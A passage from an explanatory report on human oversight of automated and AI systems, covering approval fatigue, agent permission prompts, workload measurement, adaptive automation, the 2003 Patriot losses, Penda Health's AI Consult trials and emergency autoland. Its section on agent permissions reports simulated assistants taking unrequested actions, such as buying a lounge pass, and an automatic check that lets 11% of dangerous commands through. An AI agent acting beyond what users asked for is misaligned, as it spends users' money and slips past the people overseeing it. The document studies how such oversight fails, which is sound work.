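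People who commit to an answer first may also stick to it when the AI correctly disagrees, as many of the clinicians studied by Campagner and colleagues did. Asking for a judgement first therefore suits work in which following the machine's errors would do more harm than ignoring its good advice. Judging first also takes as long as a full reading, so the radiologist with 240 reports could do it for only some of them.

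Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between assisted and unassisted work, but they do not test them. The closest evidence is a 1996 flight-simulator study by Parasuraman and others. People who took back manual control for ten minutes were better at spotting the automation's failures afterwards. During those minutes, people lose the machine's help and have to be able to do the job unaided.

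Dissanayake and colleagues found that a visible failure may have a similar but brief effect. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly done task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the programmers had seen how their first solutions performed. That could reflect feedback, practice or both. An organisation can give such feedback regularly by planting errors among real cases and telling reviewers which ones they missed, though this takes some of the reviewers' time.

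Many designers of agents favour asking the user for approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three designs on 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to decide on every action. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the person. The third group first wrote rules that set kinds of action, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never".

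| | Person approves everything | Model screens first | Person writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when shown | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Screening saved time but did not make people stricter, even though seven of the ten remaining prompts were for unrequested actions. The rules led to more unrequested actions, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about. However, Yan added some participants to the rules group without random assignment. Approving an unrequested action is also not always a mistake. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the results don't support the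 hope that people will use the attention they save to examine the remaining prompts more closely.

Prompts could also be more informative, for example by showing which files a command will delete and whether the user can get them back. This would address the 31 file reports in which users could not see what they were approving, but it remains a proposal. People may examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them and only 3% of individual permission requests. However, people often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the higher figure does not mean that they catch more dangerous actions.

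Detection improved most when an automatic check made the decision instead of a person. In Anthropic's test, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed. If a person had reviewed everything the check let through, and behaved as these testers did, they would have spent almost all their effort approving commands and raised the total stopped to only 943.

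The check also blocks some harmless commands, but the comparison doesn't include how many. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that got through. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Such agents can do less work, but their safety no longer depends on whether a tired person keeps reading the prompts.

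## Operators under heavy workload

Heavy workload is the strongest case for automation, but it is also the condition in which people check automation least. An air traffic controller with 15 aircraft and a thunderstorm will put off some tasks and rush others, so a program that does those tasks imperfectly may still do them better than she can at that moment. But she can miss the program's errors because she has too much else to do, even if she is alert, well trained and suspicious of it. In the 1993 simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people overlooked the automatic routine's failures mainly when they had other tasks to do.

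To check a suggested route properly, the controller has to work out her own, but she wanted the suggestion because she had no time to do that. Her approval can be relied on as a safeguard only at workloads where someone has tested how many bad routes she catches.

Too little work also causes problems. The National Academies note that people function better when they are highly engaged, and a quiet shift gives them little to do. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes a general who asked how missile crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The average workload on such a shift is very low, but the crew is overloaded in the final minute. A machine that takes over routine work in the quiet hours lowers the average further without reducing the load in that minute.

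### Measuring workload

The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly she thinks she performed. She then compares them in all 15 possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that added more to her workload. Each item's weight is the number of times she picks it.

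Suppose a drone operator rates mental demand at 80, time pressure at 90, effort at 70, frustration at 50, poor performance at 40 and physical demand at 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Her score is:

(5 × 80 + 4 × 90 + 3 × 70 + 2 × 50 + 1 × 40 + 0 × 10) / 15 = 74

Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here is 57, so scores from different studies may not be comparable. A bigger weakness is that she rates the work only after it ends, too late for the score to help her when she is overloaded. An hour with five unmanageable minutes may also get only a moderate score.

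A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity while she works. For example, someone supervising drones might also press a button whenever a light comes on, and she responds more slowly as the main job gets harder. But the light adds to her work, so she may neglect the drones if she takes it seriously. If she ignores it, she will look overloaded when she is only concentrating. In a real control room, it is safer to measure how quickly she answers routine radio calls, since she has to answer them anyway.

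Sensors can record signals from the body continuously without giving her anything extra to do, but other things besides workload affect them:

| Signal | Usual change as workload rises | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Widen | Brightness of the room or screen |
| Blinks | Become rarer in visual tasks | Tiredness, dry air |
| Heart | Beats faster and more evenly | Movement, speech, stress, caffeine |
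| Brain activity, from electrodes on the scalp | More slow "theta" waves at the front, fewer "alpha" waves at the back | Muscle and eye movements, and differences between people and between days |

These signals track an operator's effort more closely than their performance. Someone who gives up on an impossible task may appear to relax when she most needs help, while an expert may show high effort without missing anything. Where work arrives as separate requests, the number waiting is easier to measure and interpret, although it shows overload only after it has begun.

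### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during operation. The machine does more when the person is overloaded and less when she has time to spare. Suppose an operator supervises six delivery drones, and software estimates her workload on a scale from 0 to 100. The system might work like this:

1. The software updates its estimate every few seconds from her response times, the number of open requests and perhaps her heart rate. It could also respond to an event, such as a second drone reporting a fault.
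2. If the estimate stays above 75 for 30 seconds, the system starts to help.
3. It takes over battery checks and routes around bad weather, and leaves her to choose emergency landing sites. The display lists what it has taken.
4. It keeps those tasks until the estimate has stayed below 50 for two minutes.
5. It offers the tasks back one at a time, and each remains with the machine until she accepts it.

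How much work the system should take over from a busy operator depends on what the operator can safely lose track of. In a meta-analysis led by Onnasch, people had the most trouble returning to manual work when the automation had been choosing actions for them. The system should therefore take over routine checks before it takes over decisions.

The two thresholds prevent oscillation. Suppose a single threshold of 70 both started and ended the help. The operator reaches 80, the system takes two tasks and her score falls to 60. The system then returns the tasks and her score goes back to 80. With thresholds of 75 and 50, the system keeps the tasks when her score falls to 60, and returns them only after a drop in demand brings it down to 50. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the drop in score that the help produces.

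Help can also arrive too late. If the software averages an operator's workload signals over a minute and then waits 30 seconds to be sure, about 90 seconds may pass before it acts. In a two-minute surge, that leaves only 30 seconds of help, and the operator spends some of that time reading the software's notice. With a shorter averaging period, the software would respond faster but would also step in at every brief spike. If designers can foresee a surge, such as when several drones are due to land together, the system can take over tasks beforehand.

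Changes can also surprise people. An operator who misses the notice may waste time repeating a battery check that the machine has already made. If the system hands the check back to her without her noticing, nobody makes it, which is more dangerous. The machine in the example therefore keeps each task until she accepts it.

### System-triggered and user-triggered help

Glenn Wilson and Chris Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran some of the best-known tests of adaptive automation. In a 2000 experiment with Jared Lambert, they trained a neural network to recognise high workload from people's brain, eye and heart signals while they did several flight-like tasks at once. When the network detected overload, the system took over some of the tasks. Error fell by 44% on the steering task and 33% on the fuel-management task.

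Fewer tasks would help almost anyone, so these gains don't show that the timing mattered. Wilson and Russell tested whether it did in a 2007 experiment in which operators supervised simulated attack drones. The system slowed the drones when the operators' signals indicated overload. This improved performance more than slowing them at random times did, and thresholds set for each person worked better than a group average. In his thesis on earlier related experiments, *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, Russell reports that aid raised mission effectiveness by 67%. Slower drones would spend longer within range of enemy fire, so a gain in a simulator may overstate the benefit in combat.

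Studies of air traffic controllers are more recent and more realistic, but still small. In 2016 Pietro Aricò and colleagues had 12 student controllers use a simulator that added help when their brain signals showed high workload. The help came on mostly during the busiest traffic and lowered their workload. In 2019 Gianluca Di Flumeri and colleagues addressed underload by testing a system with 14 professional controllers. It used brain and eye signals to detect falling vigilance, then changed the level of automation to re-engage them. Neither study was large enough to show whether such systems prevent rare accidents.

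The alternative is to let the user decide when to hand over work, which avoids surprises and needs no sensors. But she must then notice that she is overloaded and reassign tasks at her busiest moment. In a 2006 comparison by Nathan Bailey and colleagues, people who switched the automation on and off themselves managed fuel less well and reported a higher workload than people whose brain signals triggered the switching. The two groups took part in separate experiments, though, so other differences may have contributed.

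The advantage of automatic switching may also take time to appear. James Christensen and Justin Estepp (2013) had people control several simulated aircraft on three days. Manual and automatic switching gave similar results on the first two days, but automatic switching did best on the third, so a one-day trial would not have shown the difference.

A reasonable compromise is for the operator to decide in advance which tasks the system may take and when. She can make those choices while she has time to think, and the system carries them out when she is busy. She should still be able to request help early or refuse it, because she may know about a coming surge that the sensors cannot detect. Two simple forms of system-triggered help are the queue-aware router described by Saketos and colleagues and the fatigue-aware router that gives a tired reviewer fewer cases.

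### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, estimate the limit from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to deal with it before she can leave it again. While one machine runs unattended, she can deal with others, so:

number supervised = neglect time / interaction time + 1

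If a drone can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise at most five. This calculation assumes that the drones are alike and independent, that no two need attention at the same time, and that the operator has no other work and can switch between drones instantly. If the operator needs 20 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, each drone takes 80 seconds of attention and the limit falls to four.

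In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the model. A drone may wait while the operator works out what is happening, while she deals with another drone, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. In their simulation, including these delays lowered the number of drones one person could control by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from lost situation awareness. Even when the drones acted by default and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. Anyone planning to add machines should therefore measure how long problems go unnoticed as well as how long they take to fix.

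### An approval queue

The same arithmetic applies to a person who approves the actions of AI agents. If each agent requests approval 10 times an hour and each request takes 20 seconds to handle, 12 agents take up 2,400 seconds, or 67% of the person's hour. Twenty agents would need 4,000 seconds, or 111% of it.

The formula gives the point at which the hour is full. An agent asks every 360 seconds, so it works alone for 340 seconds and needs attention for 20, and 340 / 20 + 1 = 18 agents. But requests don't arrive in turn. If they arrive at random and the agents carry on with other work while they wait, standard queueing theory predicts these delays:

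| Agents | Share of the hour filled | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 15 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 17 | 94% | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| 20 | 111% | Keeps growing: 20 more requests are left over each hour |

If the agents stop until they get an answer, the backlog stays short because waiting agents send no new requests. With 20 agents, each one loses about 40 seconds per request, and the reviewer still has to make a decision every 20 seconds without a break.

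Even 12 agents may be too many, because some requests need investigation. If one in ten takes two minutes, the average rises to 30 seconds, and 12 agents fill the reviewer's entire hour. If she stops investigating, she can keep up with 20 agents by spending 18 seconds on each request instead of 20, and she may hardly notice the change. Approval fatigue also pushes her to skip investigations, and a log of quick approvals will look like good supervision.

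Total waiting time also grows faster than the queue itself. In a simple version of the model by Saketos and colleagues, where one review finishes in each period, *b* queued requests wait a combined *b*(*b* + 1)/2 periods before the queue clears. At 20 seconds a review, that is about 18 minutes for a queue of 10 and 70 minutes for a queue of 20. A second reviewer is therefore much more useful before the queue builds up than afterward.

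The model also gives the queue a maximum length. Once the queue is full, the system cannot send the expert any more cases, and the machine's answer stands. Under this rule, the expert supervises the machine on quiet days but is replaced by it on busy ones, whether or not the organisation intended this. Actions such as deleting a customer's records should wait for review however long the queue is.

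### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classes as threats. It fires only if an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

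The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the accident to several failures. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had no full picture of nearby aircraft.

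The crew had about a minute to decide and little information to go on. The board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". According to the Ministry, the crew launched the missile themselves, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado.

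The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. Those attacks never came; in 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Army had prepared its crews for an overload of enemy missiles, but their main task was to recognise a rare threat among thousands of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills operators needed to track all aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

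Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements by US units, an error rate of 18%. Measured against all sorties, the losses come to about one in 20,000. Patriot observes friendly aircraft so often that it needs an extremely low error rate, so the second figure doesn't establish that it is safe. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but according to Hawley this information never reached the crews' training.

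Accounts of the F/A-18 loss conflict. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's 2017 account, units had left the system in automatic mode after the Tornado loss but put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, this allowed it to fire, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

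Hawley was closely involved in the Army's later review, but *Patriot Wars* is a personal account written years afterwards. The Central Command summary does not explain how the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. If Hawley is right, the standby rule that gave people more control also created a new way to fire by accident. In the Central Command version, extra people did not help because they confirmed one another's mistake.

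Afterwards, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with new software, displays and training. The software, displays and training matter because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could already decide whether to fire, but the system gave them little help in deciding well.

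### Reducing the load

Cutting requests is usually the easiest remedy when many of them are harmless or repetitive. If 20 agents no longer need approval to read files, and that halves their requests, the reviewer's load falls from 111% to 56%. This reduction disappears if the remaining requests take 40 seconds each, which is likely if only the hard ones are left. Cutting requests also doesn't guarantee closer checking. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts were no stricter about the ones they saw.

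If a delay does little harm, the organisation can slow the machine down. Limiting each of the 20 agents to six requests an hour brings the load to 67%, but their work takes longer. Wilson and Russell's drones could fly more slowly for a while, but operators defending against a missile can't slow it down.

Extra people are worth the cost when requests need judgement and can't wait. Managers should base staffing on the busiest hour and on how long a careful review takes. At 30 seconds a request, 20 agents would keep two reviewers busy 83% of the time and three reviewers 56%. It usually makes sense for reviewers to split the queue, since the two-person crews in Skitka's experiment missed as many unannounced events as people working alone. A second person checking the same request adds more if they have different information, such as a wider view of the airspace. Some operators can't call on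 anyone else. A lone pilot, for example, has to manage a surge with whatever help the aircraft provides.

The machine should act alone when waiting for a person would do more harm than the machine's own errors and it has proved reliable in those conditions. Hawley accepts this for a mass missile attack, in which operators who insisted on checking each shot could be overwhelmed. But the permission should end when the attack does. Commanders need to decide beforehand what counts as such an attack, who can switch automatic firing on, and what switches it off, because a crew under attack will have no time to work that out.

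## When the machine or the person has limited capability

Sometimes the machine or the person lacks the ability to do the work, whereas an overloaded operator has the ability but not the time. The machine may be given a case its makers never planned for, or the person may be untrained, exhausted or unconscious. These weaknesses call for different arrangements, because a radiologist can correct a program that misreads children's X-rays, but an unconscious pilot can't correct or approve anything.

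### Writing down an operating domain

An operating domain is useful only if people can check it before and during use. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which lands a small aircraft when the pilot cannot, is a good example because regulators have published its limits. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists them for controllers and other pilots, and the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, from the US regulator, adds a few more. The table shows some of these limits and who could make up for them:

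| Condition | What Autoland does | Who can make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft nearby | Cannot detect them, and does not respond to collision-avoidance instructions | Controllers and other pilots |
| Vehicle on the runway | Lands anyway | Airport staff |
| Closed runway | Avoids it if the software is recent and the closure notice is clear, but may otherwise choose it | Controllers and airport staff |
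| GPS signal lost | Flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns | A pilot who is able to fly |

The last column is easy to leave out, but without it nobody knows that the airport has to keep the runway clear.

Autoland can detect a lost GPS signal because it has a receiver. It has no way of detecting a truck on the runway, so it can't detect that it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. Similarly, an X-ray program can read the patient's age from the file and exclude children, but the file may not mention an old implant that causes the program to make errors.

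Developers can look for differences that nobody listed by measuring how far a new image lies from the training images, or by running several models and checking whether they disagree. Either method needs a threshold. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images fall outside the domain, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 18 images correctly and 49 by mistake, and misses two. A stricter threshold might catch those two but would send more ordinary images to the radiologist.

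### What an average score can hide

A program can also do badly on cases inside its stated domain. Suppose it is tested on 950 images of adults and 50 of children, and is right on 95% of the images overall. It could be right on 97% of the adults but only 57% of the children. In a hospital where half the patients are children, its accuracy would then be 77%.

AI Consult, a program that Penda Health uses in its clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, is uneven in this way. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and checks clinicians' notes during a visit, marking each part green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern or red for a safety-critical problem. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, asked independent physicians to look for clinically meaningful errors in a sample of visits. The table gives the share of visits with an error, by the last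 colour AI Consult produced:

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours carried almost no information for tests. A simple average of the four rows obscures this, because it gives 44%, 36% and 25%, which suggests that the colours are a useful guide throughout. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, but no more about tests than about the other parts, so disagreement alone doesn't explain why the row for tests is flat.

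AI Consult's green tick is also weak evidence that a treatment is right. The physicians found treatment errors in a third of the visits where AI Consult flagged no treatment problems, and a clinician who sees a green tick has little reason to look again.

### Novices, generalists, and tired or incapacitated people

A novice may not know what to tell the machine or how to judge its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or any other source they liked. The chatbots working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than those using other sources. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a UCSF CODEX commentary on this and related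 research, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage at this time.

A generalist without a specialist at hand can examine a patient and notice when advice doesn't fit, but may be unable to confirm a rare diagnosis. Much of Kenya's primary care depends on clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Michigan Public (2026) describes one officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest that suggested a heart defect. She says AI Consult helped her find something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist then confirmed the defect.

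Tired people still have their knowledge but use it less reliably, like the radiologists who correctly cleared fewer healthy mammograms by late morning. Advice may help them, but they will check it less reliably. Unlike a novice, they can recover with a break, so it often makes sense to postpone a decision that can wait. An incapacitated person can't use advice at all and needs a machine or another person to act for them.

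### Who gains from advice and who can check it

People who know least have the most to gain from good advice, but checking advice takes much the same knowledge as doing the work. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality.

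The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues supports the other half of the dilemma, because wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most often.

The dilemma is less severe when an answer is easier to check than to find. A clinical officer may not think of a heart defect in a child with a cough, but she can listen for a murmur if prompted. An adviser that names a sign to look for therefore suits a generalist better than one that only names a disease. This doesn't help with a scan she isn't trained to read.

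### The Penda Health studies

Clinicians had to click a button to run Penda's first version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The later version runs whenever a clinician moves on from certain fields in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The clinician can ignore a green tick and choose whether to open a yellow bell, but must acknowledge a red pop-up alert before going on. The clinician still makes every decision, so the arrangement is assistance.

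Penda had to adjust the alerts to keep clinicians from ignoring them. Early versions gave too many red alerts for missing details of a patient's history, so Penda loosened the threshold for those alerts. It also added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

Between January and April 2025, Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians in 15 clinics access to AI Consult, and they and their colleagues saw nearly 40,000 patients. The physicians who rated a sample of the records didn't know which clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues report how much errors fell and how many visits it took to prevent one, and these figures imply the following error rates for the last seven weeks:

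| Part of the visit | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Penda had no such report for about 60% of patients.

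The physicians judged what clinicians had written, so part of the improvement could reflect fuller notes rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the raters did not know which group they were rating, which limits the bias this could introduce.

The alerts had little measurable effect on treatment in the first month, when errors were 4% lower with AI Consult (interval −3 to 11). Clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the control group, where the program ran without showing its alerts. Penda then made the program faster, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group. These results don't show how much each change contributed. Ranking clinicians on unresolved alerts also pressures them to accept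 wrong alerts.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test of patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

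After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77), but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and 401 of the control group's. Agweyu and colleagues estimate between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, and call any benefit modest. But there were only about 20 failures per 1,000 to begin with, so 13 fewer would be a large improvement, and the benefit could be greater than "modest" suggests.

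Clinicians' records again improved. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, and they found no serious harm caused by the tool. But the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so it had less to improve than many clinics.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red alerts in the trial and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the outputs, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. It had rated only 42 outputs as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, so at least 674 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice the panel had not judged unsafe or inappropriate.

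The main problem was therefore that clinicians underused good advice, as in most of the diagnostic studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad may follow too much advice or too little. Clinicians may also have decided against the advice for reasons the panel could not see, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

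A fighter pilot who has fainted in a dive cannot act on advice. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014 to prevent these crashes.

Auto GCAS works without detecting whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile drawn from stored elevation data. When the path touches the profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time.

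A simplified example shows why the system can wait so long. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, losing 125 metres of height each second. If rolling upright takes 1.5 seconds, the aircraft loses about 190 metres during the roll and about 210 more during the pull-up. The system can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 400 metres above flat ground, plus a safety margin. A warning for a pilot who needs two seconds to react would have to sound 250 metres higher. Pilots who fly low on purpose would hear many such warnings when they were in no danger.

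*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) gives three design principles: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. According to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), doing no harm means that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or lead to uncontrollable flight, and that the pilot must be able to intervene.

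A nuisance activation happens when the system works as designed but nobody needed it to act. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. LeClair and colleagues point out that pilots often ignore systems that bother them or switch them off, which leaves the pilots unprotected. The designers therefore have to accept some crashes that might have been prevented by a system that intervened earlier and more intrusively.

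Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because it is older. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither gives the number of unnecessary activations alongside the saves. Some of these pilots might have recovered without it.

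That is hard to believe of a student who lost consciousness during a training flight. The Air Force Reserve Command reports that he woke to hear his instructor telling him to recover and saw the ground approaching. The system had already rolled the aircraft upright, and he then pulled up himself.

### Emergency automatic landing

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after a few seconds, which doesn't help if the pilot is still unconscious. Emergency Autoland takes over the rest of the flight and lands the aircraft. The Air Current traces the idea for Autoland to a 1999 Learjet crash, in which the cabin lost pressure and everyone aboard became incapacitated.

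Anyone on board can start Autoland with a button. It can also start itself after erratic flying, an emergency descent or a long period without pilot activity. Before an automatic start, it checks for a response from the pilot, and someone has about two minutes to cancel. Autoland then sends an emergency signal, announces its plans by radio and chooses an airport up to 200 nautical miles away. It flies straight for 25 seconds to give controllers time to move other aircraft, then flies the approach, lands and brakes.

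It can be worth letting the machine take over even if it flies less well than a healthy pilot. Suppose the machine lands safely 95% of the time, a healthy crew almost always does, and a flight with an incapacitated pilot ends safely 5% of the time without help. Taking over raises the chance of a safe landing by 90 percentage points if the pilot is incapacitated and lowers it by about 5 if the pilot is well. On those figures, the machine should take over once the chance of incapacitation exceeds about 5%. Letting a healthy pilot cancel the takeover further reduces the harm from a mistake.

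Both pilots stayed conscious during the first real emergency use of Garmin Autoland. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and the system engaged automatically. They left it on because of cloud, mountains, ice and the unexplained loss of pressure. The system announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio and landed the plane safely near Denver.

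Autoland is designed to replace the pilots, but here they supervised it and were ready to take over. This flight shows that it can land a plane in a real emergency, but not how it would perform if nobody could step in. Its radio message was also wrong because the system apparently could not tell an unconscious crew from one that chose not to intervene. Controllers relying on that message alone would have been misinformed about the crew's condition.

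AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 aircraft have emergency autoland. Most demand is for single-pilot aircraft, where passengers may have no other way to land if the pilot can't fly. Airlines that want to fly with smaller crews would face the same risk with many more people on board.

### When both are weak

Suppose a health worker with six months' training runs a remote clinic alone. She has a program that suggests diagnoses, but its developers trained it mostly on adults, and a parent brings in a feverish baby. A deferral rule would pass the case from the program to her, which only moves it from one weak decision-maker to another. The clinic has four better options:

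| Option | What it would mean here | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the task | For babies, the program only prompts her to measure temperature and breathing and to refer those beyond set limits | Some sick babies have normal readings |
| Call remote help | A doctor examines the baby by video and decides | Needs a connection, a free doctor and a worker who can describe the signs |
| Slow down | She keeps the baby at the clinic and repeats the measurements before deciding | Some infections kill within hours |
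| Do not deploy | She follows a printed guideline and refers when in doubt | Her own mistakes remain |

It usually makes sense to narrow the task first, because this replaces a judgement that neither the person nor the machine can make with steps that both can carry out. Remote help adds the missing knowledge, so it suits cases those steps don't cover. Slowing down is worthwhile only if waiting brings new information or gives help time to arrive. Autoland combines a narrow task with remote help. It only lands the aircraft, and controllers clear traffic that it cannot detect.

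Leaving the program out can also be the best choice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 feverish babies are dangerously ill, and the worker alone would send 35 of the 50 to hospital. The program's warnings lead her to send five more of these babies, but its green ticks persuade her not to send eight of the original 35. She now sends 32, so the program has made care worse even though all five extra warnings were right. The clinic could remove the green tick and show only warnings, although she might come to take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

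A machine has to be compared with the help people would get without it. Autoland meets this standard because the alternative may be a crash. People in Bean's study did just as well without the chatbots, so the chatbots did not meet it. The remote clinic should keep the program switched off for babies until a trial there shows that its warnings save more babies than its reassurance harms.

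## Handing control back to a person

Autoland takes control when a pilot cannot fly. Handing control from a machine to a person is harder to get right, because the machine usually disengages when conditions are already difficult, and the person may have been doing something else until then.

### From the alert to steady control

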